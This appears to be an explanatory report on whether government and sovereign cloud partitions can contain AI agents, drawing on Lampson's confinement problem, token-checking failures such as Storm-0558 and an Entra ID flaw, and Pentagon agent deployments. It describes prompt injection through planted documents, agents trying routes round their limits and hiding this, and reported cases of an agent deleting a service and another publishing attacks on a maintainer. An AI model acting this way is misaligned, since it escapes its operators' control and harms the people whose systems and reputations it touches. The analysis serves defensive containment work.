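# Sovereign and government cloud partitions as containment boundaries for AI agents

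## Cloud partitions and the containment of AI agents

A cloud partition is a group of data centres with its own accounts, identity system and service addresses, which a cloud provider runs separately from the rest of its business. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and other providers sell partitions to governments, armed forces and regulated companies, whose data must stay in a certain country or be kept from certain people. Since late 2025, some of these customers have also been running large numbers of AI agents inside partitions. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as searching a file store, drafting a report from the results and emailing it to a colleague. The main government partitions predate such agents, and a boundary that satisfies a regulator may or may not contain an agent that makes a mistake, follows an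 outsider's instructions or pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

### How a cloud is divided

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and software that customers use over a network. The machines are in data centres, which the provider groups into regions by geographic area. In a guide for US public-sector customers, AWS describes each of its regions as several physically separate zones, each with one or more data centres. The customer usually chooses the region where a file is stored or a program runs.

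Many customers share the machines in a region. Each has a tenant, a logically separate space within the shared cloud. Only software keeps one tenant's files separate from another's, so a ministry and a games company may run programs on the same physical server without either seeing the other.

Suppose a military supply office wants to keep its stock records in the cloud. A staff member uses the provider's administrative web page, called the console, to request a storage area and set who may read it. These requests are carried out by the control plane, the administrative systems that create, change and delete cloud resources. The daily reading and writing of stock records then goes through the storage service itself. An agent with access only to the records can misread or corrupt them, while one with access to the control plane can delete the whole storage area, open it to strangers or start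 a hundred new servers.

Each of these requests needs proof of authority. A credential is anything a person or program presents to prove its identity or authority, such as a password or a key. When someone signs in, the identity system checks the credential and issues a token, a short-term digital credential that identifies the bearer and lists what the bearer may access. The person's software attaches the token to every later request. The service receiving the request typically checks that the token has a valid signature, has not expired and covers the action, then carries out the request. The identity system signs tokens with a signing key, and anyone who holds that key can create tokens that pass the signature check. Many organisations also use identity federation, in which one identity system accepts identities verified by another, so that an employee can, for example, sign in to a supplier's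 system with an employer's account.

An agent uses either its own token or its user's, and a storage service will generally treat its request like any other request that carries that token.

Partitions divide the cloud at a higher level than tenants or regions. According to AWS's documentation page *Partitions*, every region belongs to exactly one partition, and each partition has an independent identity system. AWS has separate partitions for its ordinary commercial regions, its regions in China, and AWS GovCloud (US), which is for American government work. Credentials from one partition do not work on resources in another, and the features that copy data or connect networks between regions do not work across partitions. AWS calls this "a hard boundary", but its public-sector guide mentions "limited use cases" for integrating services across partitions and refers interested customers to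 an AWS architect.

Microsoft's equivalents are its national clouds, which it describes as "physically isolated instances of Azure". Each has its own administrative portal and its own addresses for signing in and obtaining tokens, and developers must register an application in each national cloud where they want it to work.

### Four kinds of boundary

Providers use words such as "sovereign" and "isolated" for products that separate different things. The least restrictive arrangement is data residency, a commitment to store specified data, and sometimes to process it, in a named place. An American agency can get this without GovCloud by using the US regions of AWS's standard partition, but the agency is then responsible for setting the rules that stop its data from going to other regions. Data residency alone doesn't restrict where the data can be accessed from. In both partitions, AWS says,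 the customer is responsible for controlling who can access the data, including from abroad.

A government partition also restricts who can use and administer it. AWS grants GovCloud accounts only to US persons working for US organisations, and only US citizens administer the regions, from within the United States. AWS cannot see what customers upload, so it treats all customer data there as regulated. A sovereign cloud is designed to let one jurisdiction control where data is stored, who operates the systems and which law applies. Some sovereign clouds are separate partitions, such as Azure in China, which the Chinese company 21Vianet operates. Such arrangements can end, as when Microsoft closed its German national cloud in October 2021 and had its customers migrate.

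AWS offers further partitions accredited for Secret and Top Secret data. The US Defense Department's Impact Levels grade clouds by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 is the highest level for controlled unclassified information, which the government must still protect. Level 6 covers information up to Secret. Level 7 covers clouds for top secret and other highly sensitive national security information, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*.

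An air-gapped enclave is a computing environment with no ordinary network connection to the internet or to less trusted networks. Google sells one form of it as Google Distributed Cloud, hardware and software that a customer can install in its own building and run without any link to Google. Data still has to move in and out, either on storage media that people carry or through a cross-domain transfer, which is a controlled movement of data between networks of different classification.

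| Kind of boundary | Example | What it separates | What remains shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-residency region | A US region of AWS's standard partition, with customer rules that block other regions | The place where data lies from other places | The identity system and provider staff of the worldwide commercial cloud |
| Government or sovereign partition | AWS GovCloud (US); Azure Government | Accounts, identity system and service addresses; in GovCloud, administrators by citizenship too | The provider's software and corporate ownership; often the public internet |
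| Provider-operated classified region | AWS's partitions for Secret and Top Secret work | Classified work from the internet and from less sensitive networks, as well as accounts and identities | The provider's software and operating staff; approved transfers |
| Air-gapped enclave on the customer's premises | Google Distributed Cloud in its air-gapped form | Building, hardware and network from those of the provider | The provider's software and updates; whatever people carry in or out |

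The boundaries further down the table are harder for an outsider to cross, but they do not limit an agent inside to the same degree. An agent with permission to delete a database can do so in an air-gapped region just as it can in a commercial one.

### From confinement to containment

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described a version of this problem long before cloud computing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), he asked how to run a program so that it cannot transmit information to anyone except its caller. He had in mind a customer who gives private data to a service that somebody else wrote. The service can harm the customer by doing the work badly or by leaking the data to the service's owner. Bad work leaves evidence in the form of a wrong answer, but Lampson observed that a leak generally leaves no sign.

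Lampson sorted the ways a program can leak information into three groups. It can leave data in storage that another program reads later. It can use a legitimate channel, such as the bill the service has to send, whose figures could encode more than a price. Or it can use what he named a covert channel, one never meant to carry information, such as the load the program puts on a shared computer, which another program can observe. He thought the supervising software could block misuse of storage by fairly simple means if its designers had found every kind of storage the system offered, which he saw as the main difficulty.

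Complete isolation would also solve the problem, because a program that calls no other program cannot leak through one. In *The Confinement Problem*, a set of lecture slides on Lampson's note, Campbell lists total isolation as impractical and instead gives the rule that a confined program may call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts. This rule is demanding for agents, which are useful largely because they call other things (a search service, a mail system, a colleague's agent). Each of those, and whatever it calls in turn, would have to meet the same condition.

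Containment means keeping an agent's actions, and the information it can pass on, within limits set in advance, even if the agent misbehaves. This is a wider aim than confinement. Lampson's note dealt with leaks, but an agent's operator also has to consider deletions, payments, changed permissions and messages to strangers. An agent is also harder to check beforehand than a conventional program, whose written instructions a reviewer can, with effort, read. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody can yet read its parameters and tell reliably what it will do with an unfamiliar document.

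Cloud partitions serve purposes other than containing AI agents. AWS recommends GovCloud for export-controlled data, which foreign nationals may not access without an exemption, and for customers who want an environment open only to US persons. Microsoft gives data residency, sovereignty and compliance as the reasons for its national clouds. These designs guard against foreigners without the right status, intruders and outsiders with no account. An agent has already passed that check, because a member of staff built it, gave it access and directed it to the data.

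The partition is still useful for containment because its identity system is separate, so credentials from GovCloud do not work in commercial regions, or the reverse. An agent in GovCloud that found an administrator's GovCloud credential could do great damage there but could not use it in a commercial region. The partition therefore limits how far one stolen or misused credential reaches, but it has much less effect on what an agent does within that limit. It does not by itself stop egress, meaning traffic or data leaving the environment, over any internet connection that the customer has left open. It also does not block a foolish deletion if the request carries a valid token.

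### Three agents and four tests

How well a boundary contains an agent depends on how the agent fails. One kind of failure is a mistake. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) recounts a case that the Financial Times first reported, in which an AWS agent called Kiro was supposed to upgrade a software service. It purportedly deleted the service to start over, without needing a human's permission, and a 13-hour outage followed. On that account, the agent crossed no boundary, because it already had the power to delete the service.

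An outsider can also hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the agent reads. The attack is possible because a language model receives its user's orders and the contents of a document as one body of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. For example, a supplier might send the stock office an invoice containing instructions to the agent. The supplier needs no credential to do this. If the agent obeys, it acts with its own valid token, and the logs show an authorised program doing things it had permission to do.

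The hardest case is an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it. In a mild example reported by Breaking Defense, a programmer in charge of a public resource for the Python programming language rejected an agent's request to change the code. The agent then wrote and published essays accusing him of prejudice against AIs, apparently without any human telling it to, although a private instruction from its owner would look much the same from outside. A more serious case would be an agent that searched for ways around its limits and concealed the search. An erring agent runs into a gap by accident and usually leaves a visible mess, but an agent with its own goal might try one route after another, and might prefer the routes that leave no trace, which are the ones Lampson worried about.

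Four tests apply to any of the boundaries in the table:

- Who can enter? People and programs have to show credentials. Documents, web pages and emails often come in without any, and for an agent they can work as instructions.
- What can leave? The answer has to include the legitimate channels, such as search queries, reports and outgoing mail, as well as open network connections.
- What can be changed inside? This depends on the agent's permissions over data and, above all, over the control plane.
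- Who else can reach in? The provider's staff, its software suppliers and the customer's other connected systems may all have a path.

The harm an agent can do by mistake depends almost entirely on what it can change. An outsider who hijacks an agent to steal data needs a way to get text to the agent and a way to get the data out, so closing either one prevents the theft, although a hijacked agent with no way to send data out can still destroy things. For an agent with its own goal, all four tests matter together, because it could use one opening to widen another, for instance by changing a permission so that a blocked connection opens.

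### Agents on GenAI.mil

The largest public example comes from the US Defense Department, which also calls itself the Department of War. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal through which its roughly three million service members, civilians and contractors can use commercial AI models on unclassified work up to Impact Level 5. Google's Gemini was the first model. In March 2026 the department added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff who cannot program create a working agent by describing a task in ordinary language. According to the Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer*, these agents can perform multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be shared with a whole team "for immediate deployment".

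A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that staff had built over 103,000 agents by mid-April, less than five weeks after the launch, and had run more than 1.1 million sessions, where a session is one person's use of one agent. That is an average of about eleven sessions per agent, or fewer than two a week at the official's figure of about 180,000 weekly sessions. Some agents had thousands of users, so many of the others must have been experiments that their makers opened a few times and abandoned. Later that month, DefenseScoop (2026) reported a similar total, 100,000, from a named official, Glassman.

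After April the department's figures are larger and less precise. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release of 1 May, reported over 1.3 million users and "hundreds of thousands of agents" in the platform's first five months. On 26 June the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) raised the number of users to over 1.6 million and repeated the phrase about agents. "Hundreds of thousands" should mean at least 200,000, but at the pace of the first five weeks, staff would have built only about 150,000 agents by 1 May. Either staff began building agents much faster in the second half of April, or the press office counted more loosely than the official had. Neither release defines "agent".

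The figure of half a million agents has a weaker source, Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by the public-sector arm of Google, which makes Agent Designer. The department's wording is consistent with that number but does not confirm it. A similar figure counts people rather than agents. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*, reported in September that 1.7 million personnel had used the platform and that about 500,000 of them did so nearly every day. For agents, the same article repeated April's figure of 100,000. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, had already reported 1.7 million users in early July, so the number of users seems to have levelled off over the summer. The best-supported statement about agents is that there were just over 100,000 in mid-April and,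 by the department's less exact count, at least twice that by May.

Even the lower figure changes the problem of containment. A security office can examine a dozen agents one by one, but not 100,000 made by people with no software training and passed from colleague to colleague. The limits therefore have to come from the platform and from each agent's permissions. The number of ways to build agents is growing too. In August the department added Grok for Government and ChatGPT Mil, a military version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had announced in February in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* describes ChatGPT Mil as including custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular purpose.

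Officials present the Level 5 authorisation as the main assurance. The official who spoke to Breaking Defense said it shows that the agents meet "rigorous security controls" for handling the department's information, within a framework of "clear operational boundaries". Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the AI office, also pointed to a test team that works on the safety and reliability of AI workflows. The authorisation is good evidence about who can enter and where the data sits, but weaker evidence about what can leave. At the platform's launch, CDAO advertised that Gemini grounds its answers in Google Search, which should make them more accurate. Any agent with that feature has a legitimate channel for sending words out and bringing web text back, and the safety of that channel depends on how the department and Google have built the connection.

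Some of the department's examiners do treat the environment as a containment boundary for the model. A former defence official told Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that, during the approval of a new model, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment while the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. Nextgov reported no findings from that work. The results will matter more as the models move to more sensitive networks. In the spring, the department signed agreements with eight companies for its classified systems. In September, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, told the conference covered by Harper that frontier models would go onto the department's Secret and Top Secret networks and into special access programmes, which restrict information even among people with Top Secret clearance.

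## Separate identity systems and failures in checking tokens

A partition blocks outside agents mainly by rejecting their credentials. Suppose the military supply office from the earlier example keeps its stock records in AWS GovCloud and also runs a reporting agent in a commercial AWS account, where the agent has administrator permissions. While compiling a report, the agent finds a mention of the GovCloud records and tries to read them.

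### A request from one partition to another

The agent's software first needs the name of the records and GovCloud's own service address. AWS gives every resource a formal name that includes its partition's identifier, which is "aws" for the commercial regions and "aws-us-gov" for GovCloud. tecRacer's *Working with AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) gives the identifier "aws-eusc" for the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a partition in Germany for European customers. Neither the name nor the address proves anything about the agent, and the agent can often reach the address over the public internet, so nothing has stopped it so far.

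Next, the request needs proof of who sent it. Many cloud systems use bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that AWS instead gives each customer unique keys for each user or role. The agent's software derives a narrower key from its own and signs the request with it. The signature can authorise only that specific action, so somebody who intercepted the signed request could not turn it into a different one.

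To check the signature on the agent's request, the storage service in GovCloud needs a record of the agent's key. GovCloud's separate identity system has no such record, so the service refuses the request. AWS documents only the refusal, but the missing record is the likely explanation, given how AWS's signatures work.

The service refuses the request before it checks permissions. In an ordinary denial, the service has identified the caller but finds no rule that allows the action, and an administrator can allow it by adding one. Here the service cannot identify the caller, so the agent's administrator rights in the commercial account make no difference, and neither would any further rights it granted itself there.

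The agent has few ordinary ways around the refusal. It could request a new credential, but the commercial identity system would only issue another commercial one. AWS's features for copying data and joining networks don't work across partitions either. A GovCloud credential left where the agent could find it would work, and some customers deliberately use such credentials to link partitions.

To make the same attempt on Microsoft's cloud, the agent would sign in to the global version of Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory), Microsoft's identity system, and receive a signed token. If it presented that token to a service in Azure Government, the service would look for a matching key among its own cloud's keys. Mollema states in *One Token to rule them all* (2025) that Microsoft's national clouds use their own signing keys. If so, the service would find no match and reject the token, whatever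 else the token contained.

### What is separate in each partition

Besides separate identities, the European Sovereign Cloud has its own domain name system and certificate provider, according to cloudonaut's field report *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)*. The domain name system turns service names into network addresses, and servers use the certificates to prove what they are. If a partition relied on the commercial cloud for either, a fault there could stop or misdirect the partition's traffic. The service addresses are under a European domain. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the infrastructure as "physically and logically separate from other AWS Regions" and operated by EU residents.

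AWS also keeps customers' administrative information inside the EU. In Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*, Sébastien Stormacq of AWS gave roles, permissions, resource labels and configurations as examples. This information is sensitive because an intruder, or an agent trying to escape, can use a list of roles and permissions to identify which accounts are worth taking over.

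The European partition lacks some features of the commercial cloud, and each missing feature removes a possible route in. AWS's identity guide for the partition lists only regional addresses, not a global one, for the service that issues temporary credentials, and no delegated access for outside software vendors. These absences may not last. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, which draws partly on an analyst's launch-day testing, predicted that AWS would quickly move more existing features into the partition.

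| | AWS commercial regions and GovCloud | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Microsoft's national clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity system | Independent in each partition | Its own, inside the EU | Users sign in separately in each cloud |
| Service addresses | Separate | Separate, under a European domain | Separate, including portals and sign-in pages |
| Copying data or joining networks across the boundary | AWS does not support it | The same, if AWS's general rule for partitions applies | Not covered in Microsoft's overview |
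| Keys that sign tokens | Not covered on AWS's page about partitions | Not covered in AWS's identity guide | Separate, according to Mollema |

The gap over signing keys is less serious than it looks for Microsoft, because identity systems publish the public half of their signing keys so that services can check tokens. Other researchers can therefore check Mollema's remark by comparing one cloud's keys with another's. AWS customers can see that the partitions have separate accounts, names and addresses, but not how AWS stores and protects the secrets behind them.

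Neither company's overview explains how much identity software the partitions have in common. A provider has good reason to write such software once and install it everywhere, in which case a programming mistake would be present in every partition, even if each had separate keys. AWS states that its European partition has "no critical dependencies on non-EU infrastructure" and can continue operating indefinitely if it loses its connection to the rest of the world. That promise covers continued operation but doesn't rule out routine connections for less critical purposes, and a containment assessment would need a list of any such connections.

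Microsoft's overview of its national clouds also mentions, in a note about billing, guest accounts from another national cloud. Microsoft authenticates users separately in each cloud, but the note implies that a customer can arrange for some identities to be used across clouds.

### Five checks on a token

Services check whether a token is genuine using a method that depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys, which Microsoft (2023) described in an analysis of 14 July 2023. The identity system signs each token with a private key and publishes a matching public key. A service can use the public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed the token, but not to sign new tokens. The signature alone doesn't show whether the identity system issued the token or a thief made it with a stolen private key. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some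 of the cryptography that protects the internet, but their statement names no algorithms, so it is unclear whether the methods used to sign tokens are affected.

Before it considers what a token permits, a service should make five checks:

- **Signature.** The service confirms that a key it trusts signed the token and that nobody has altered the contents since.
- **Issuer.** It confirms that the token comes from the right identity system for this kind of account, and that the key belongs to that system.
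- **Tenant.** It confirms that the token is valid for the customer whose data the request concerns.
- **Intended recipient.** It confirms that the token is meant for this service. A token for a calendar should not work on a file store.
- **Expiry.** It confirms that the token is still within its period of validity.

A service without the right public key cannot verify a token's signature, so it refuses the token even if nobody planned for that case. The other four checks are comparisons that a programmer has to write or get from a shared library. If the programmer leaves one out, the service still works in testing and daily use, because honest users' tokens would have passed the check anyway. The gap can last until somebody sends a token that ought to fail.

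A token from another partition should fail both the signature and issuer checks, but a token from another tenant in the same cloud may be signed with a trusted key and name the correct issuer, so that only the tenant check can reject it. Two failures in Microsoft's public cloud, in 2023 and 2025, each resulted from one missing comparison.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023, intruders read email at 22 organisations that used Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. They also broke into 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft called the group Storm-0558 at the time and now tracks it as Antique Typhoon. US investigators have linked it to the Chinese state. Its victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board,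 the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The intruders made their own tokens using a stolen private signing key, which Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts such as personal email. When Microsoft (2023) disclosed the intrusion on 11 July, it explained that it managed consumer and enterprise keys in separate systems and that each kind was supposed to be valid only in its own system. A stolen consumer key should therefore have endangered only consumer mail.

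The separation had broken down some years earlier. Customers wanted applications that worked with both consumer and enterprise accounts, so in September 2018 Microsoft began publishing both sets of public keys at a common address. A service that used this address had to check which set a key belonged to. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) reports that the company updated its written guidance on this check but not the code library that developers used. The library verified signatures but left developers to check the issuer. When the mail developers adopted the common address in 2022, they assumed the library performed all the necessary checks and didn't add their own. As a result, the mail system would accept a consumer key's signature on a request for enterprise email.

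Of the five checks, only the issuer check was missing. The signature passed because the key was genuine. The tenant, recipient and expiry checks could not have helped much, since anyone who holds a signing key can fill those fields with acceptable values. Only comparing the key with the kind of account would have exposed the forgery.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but staff still had to replace the consumer system's keys by hand. After this process contributed to a large outage, Microsoft stopped replacing the keys altogether in 2021, and it had no automatic alert for old ones. The Board found that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys, either by hand or automatically.

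The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. It did so on 15 and 16 June, through an alert that its security staff had written and nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The alert used a log of which applications were opening which mailboxes, which Microsoft then supplied only to customers with a premium licence. Few if any of the other victims had the log, and Microsoft could not give them records for a period when it had not been collecting any. A forged token makes an intruder look like an authorised user. The evidence against these intruders was a pattern of behaviour, in which an unfamiliar application read particular people's mail. An AI agent that used a valid token for the wrong purpose would leave the same kind of evidence.

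Microsoft understood the problem on 26 June. It blocked tokens signed with the stolen key in its web mail service on 27 June, had replaced the key by 29 June, and blocked previously issued tokens for the affected consumers on 3 July. The Board's chronology lists the key as invalidated on 24 June, before Microsoft knew that a stolen key was involved, so Microsoft's dates are more plausible. Microsoft also corrected the libraries so that they check a key's scope automatically, issued new signing keys, and moved the consumer keys to the better-protected store it used for enterprise keys. It fixed a separate flaw that had let the intruders obtain new tokens by presenting old ones.

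How the intruders got the key remains unresolved. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it announced a probable explanation: a system had crashed in April 2021, a copy of its memory had accidentally included the key, and staff had moved that copy to a less protected network, where the intruders found it through an engineer's account. In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction to the announcement, saying that it had not found any such copy containing the key. It still considers it most likely that operational errors let the key leave the secure environment and that the intruders reached it through the engineer's account. The intruders had compromised an engineer in 2021, after Microsoft bought the engineer's company and connected an already infected laptop to its own network, but Microsoft has no direct evidence linking that intrusion to the key. The Board considered losing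 a key by unknown means far more serious than losing it by a known route, because Microsoft cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness. The Board also did not rule out that the group took other keys.

### Which cloud held the mailboxes

The intrusion is often cited in discussions of government cloud security, but whether it tested a partition depends on where the mailboxes were. The Board's report does not establish their location. It refers to Exchange Online throughout and mentions only that the State Department had bought Microsoft's "government agency-focused G5 license" for the extra logs.

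A cloud product licensed to governments may run in the commercial cloud rather than in a separate government partition. Richard Wakeman of Microsoft explains the difference in *History of Microsoft Cloud Offerings leading to the US Sovereign Cloud* (2021, updated 2025). Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, or GCC, keeps data from its main services in the United States and allows only screened personnel to access customers' content, but it is an enclave within the commercial cloud and uses the commercial version of Entra ID. Microsoft's service description, *Office 365 GCC*, confirms that GCC "operates in conjunction with Azure Public Cloud". GCC High, which belongs to a separate national cloud, and a version for the Defense Department both use Azure Government's separate identity system.

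The Board's report does not identify the cloud environment that held the State Department's stolen email, but Microsoft's July 2023 analysis places the affected accounts "in the public cloud" and adds, "No other environment was impacted." The email therefore came from the commercial cloud or its GCC enclave, not from GCC High or another environment in Azure Government. Consistent with this, the Board's report notes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recreated parts of the intrusion in a commercial test tenant.

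Storm-0558 thus crossed from the consumer identity system to the enterprise one, and from outside into many separate tenants, all within one cloud. It did not cross between partitions, but the evidence does not show whether it could have. The Board wrote that the key gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world", which might seem to include the national clouds, but it presented no evidence about them. Microsoft's statement covers only what the intruders did, and they chose their targets selectively, so they may never have tried to enter a national cloud. The statement also depends on the logs that Microsoft still had, which may not have covered the beginning of the campaign under a standard 30-day retention period.

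### A missing tenant check in Entra ID

Two years later, Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch specialist in the security of Microsoft's identity systems, found a comparable gap that required no stolen key. While preparing conference talks in July 2025, he examined "actor tokens", which Microsoft had not documented publicly. Microsoft's own services use these tokens to communicate with each other on a user's behalf. For instance, the mail service can present one to another service and act as the person whose mailbox it is handling.

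An older interface to Entra ID's directory accepted these tokens without properly checking which tenant they came from. With a token from his own test tenant, Mollema could have acted as any user in any other tenant, including its global administrator, who has the most authority. An intruder could then create accounts, change permissions and get into the customer's email, files and cloud servers. Mollema tried the individual steps only in tenants where he was authorized to.

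The other four checks would not have caught the problem. Entra ID had issued the token for that interface, and the token had not expired. Microsoft's private keys were safe throughout. The only fault was that the request used a token from one customer's tenant to ask for another's data, and the interface did not check that the two tenants matched. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, classifies the weakness as improper authentication. According to The Stack, the vulnerability received a severity score of 9 out of 10.

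The design of the tokens made the consequences worse. They lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke them in that time. They were exempt from customers' sign-in restrictions, such as those based on device or location, so stricter settings would not have protected a tenant. Entra ID kept no record of issuing them, and the old interface did not log what anyone read through it. Changes to a tenant usually left a record, but they looked like the work of a legitimate administrator.

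Mollema reported the flaw to Microsoft on 14 July 2025, the day he found it. Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide on 17 July and confirmed on 23 July that it had solved the problem. On 6 August it also blocked customers' applications from requesting such tokens for the old interface. It published the vulnerability record on 4 September, noting that customers did not need to do anything.

SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* reports that neither Mollema nor Microsoft found any evidence that the flaw had been exploited. Microsoft's conclusion rests on internal monitoring that customers cannot access. Customers can use a query Mollema published to search their own records for suspicious changes, but they cannot rule out that somebody read their directories. The lack of known attacks is therefore reasonably strong evidence against large-scale tampering,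 but weaker evidence against undetected reading.

GCC customers were probably as exposed as commercial ones, because GCC uses the public cloud's version of Entra ID. National clouds were probably not exposed to attack from outside. Mollema reasons that each national cloud signs tokens with its own keys, so a service there would be unlikely to accept a token that the public cloud had signed. He could not test this because he had no tenant in any national cloud. He also thought the flaw would probably have worked between two tenants in the same national cloud, though he called that speculation.

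Both of his judgements are plausible. The first assumes that the old interface in each national cloud trusted only that cloud's keys. Microsoft's design makes this likely, but in 2023 the mail system trusted a set of keys it was supposed to reject, and nobody noticed for about a year. The second follows if the national clouds ran the same code, because separate keys would not protect customers in the same cloud from each other if the tenant check was missing.

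### Separate keys and separate tenants

In both cases, a single missing comparison in one service gave access to almost any customer in Microsoft's public cloud. The customers' separate administrators, passwords and security rules did not prevent this, because the service had already accepted the false token as genuine. Separate keys offer stronger protection because they do not depend on every programmer remembering every check. A service that has never received another partition's public keys will refuse that partition's tokens even if it lacks a tenant check.

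Separate keys protect a partition only if its services reject keys from outside it, and the provider has to preserve that restriction each time it adds a convenient feature. Microsoft's consumer and enterprise systems had separate keys in 2023, but the intrusion succeeded because the mail system trusted both sets. Microsoft's 2018 decision to publish both sets of keys at one address was a reasonable response to customer requests, and the danger appeared only when another team relied on it four years later. Customers who work in both a commercial and a government cloud have similar reasons to want one set of tools for both.

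Some providers give individual tenants part of the protection that a partition offers. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Oracle requires each customer to sign every request with its own key pair, so a stolen key affects only one customer. AWS's signed requests also depend on keys that are unique to each customer's users and roles. Google has rebuilt much of its identity system around a database of the credentials it has issued. It can check incoming credentials against this database, which would expose a forgery even if the thief had a copy of the signing key. This check would not have stopped an attacker from using the 2025 flaw, because Entra ID had in fact issued the token. It also does not work for outside companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's identity system.

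The Board recommended these practices to all providers, along with automatic key replacement (monthly, for example) and a single library for checking tokens across all of a provider's services. It found that at least one major provider already used each of its recommended methods, but that US government security requirements did not consistently include sound practice in managing keys or issuing tokens. An authorisation for government use is therefore weak evidence that a cloud has any particular protection, so an agency has to ask its provider which ones it has.

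For AI agents, the most worrying feature of the two flaws is that someone could find them by trying requests that should fail. Mollema found his by changing the tenant in a test request and expecting a refusal. Microsoft does not know how Storm-0558 discovered that a consumer key worked on enterprise mail, but it speculated that the group used trial and error. An agent pursuing its own goal, or an outsider's, could make many such attempts with little effort. Most would fail, and a provider that watched for unusual failures might catch the agent. But if a tenant check were missing, the service would treat the successful request as normal use.

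Inside a partition, such an agent would have fewer other tenants to reach, and who they are depends on the partition. GCC High serves cabinet-level agencies and defence contractors, so a missing tenant check there could give a contractor's agent access to a department's files. cloudonaut points out that the European Sovereign Cloud, unlike GovCloud, is open to all customers. A ministry that moves there gets an identity system separate from the rest of AWS, but it shares that system with any company that opens an account.

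## Links that customers build between partitions

A partition rejects credentials issued outside it but accepts any valid credential its own customers issue, including one they give to a person or program across the boundary. Customers often have good reasons to do this. For example, the military supply office orders goods through a commercial AWS account but keeps its stock records in GovCloud, and someone has to compare the orders with the records.

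### Why organisations reconnect partitions

Many organisations have staff who work in both clouds. In *Streamline user management across Microsoft clouds*, Joseph Dadzie of Microsoft (2025) describes customers who invite users by hand or maintain scripts to manage thousands of accounts. These methods are error-prone and can leave people with access they should have lost. A shared staff directory lets an organisation remove a departing employee from both clouds at once, so a link can also improve security.

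Customers also link partitions for failover, which means switching to a second set of systems when the first becomes unavailable. AWS's *Sovereign failover* proposes the European Sovereign Cloud as a second site for customers who fear that a new law or a political dispute could cut them off from the first. The cheapest version keeps only backups in the second partition. The most demanding version runs full systems in both partitions and synchronises them continually, which sends much more traffic over the link. Neither version protects against an agent that can delete both the main system and its copy.

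Organisations also want to write software once and install it in both partitions. *Bridging AWS Islands* (Gaj, 2026), a talk by a cloud architect at Danske Bank, demonstrates a single codebase that installs an application in AWS's commercial regions and in the European Sovereign Cloud. Sharing code saves work and makes it easier to keep security settings consistent, but anyone who changes the code can affect both partitions.

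Security teams have a similar reason to combine their records. Reed's post on AWS's security blog, *Transfer data across AWS partitions with IAM Roles Anywhere*, mentions enterprises that need to combine security, operational and compliance data from several partitions. An intruder who moves between partitions leaves part of the trail in each, and a team that sees only one part may miss the intrusion. A one-way copy of the logs is enough for this purpose. AWS also describes control planes that manage systems in several partitions, and these need permission to make changes in each one.

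AWS warns that links between partitions add cost, complexity and security work, and advises customers to build them only when truly required.

### Guest access and synchronised accounts at Microsoft

Microsoft made guest access between its clouds generally available in February 2023 (Goldstein, 2023, *Collaborate securely across organizational boundaries and Microsoft clouds*). The feature can connect the global cloud with Azure Government or Azure in China. It is off by default, and an administrator on each side has to enable the other cloud. Even then, Microsoft blocks each organisation in that cloud until the administrator adds its tenant by identifier. Administrators can also limit access to specific users, groups or applications.

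The link lets a person use an account in one partition to sign in to resources in another. An analyst with a commercial account signs in to her own tenant, and the Azure Government tenant accepts her as a guest under its own rules. She can then open the web applications, SharePoint files and Power BI reports that it shares with her. The two clouds' separate signing keys do not prevent this, because the customer has configured the government tenant to accept her identity. The customer can also configure it to accept her home tenant's multifactor authentication and device checks, in which case its security depends partly on checks made in the commercial cloud.

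Cross-cloud synchronisation, which Microsoft released as a public preview in June 2025, automates the creation of such accounts. An administrator in the source tenant selects the users, and about every 40 minutes Microsoft's software creates, updates or deletes matching accounts in the target tenant. The target's administrators must first permit this and can stop it at any time. According to Microsoft's *What is cross-tenant synchronization?*, the feature synchronises only the source tenant's own members, not its guests, so nobody can use it to pass through one tenant into the next. It cannot synchronise groups between clouds.

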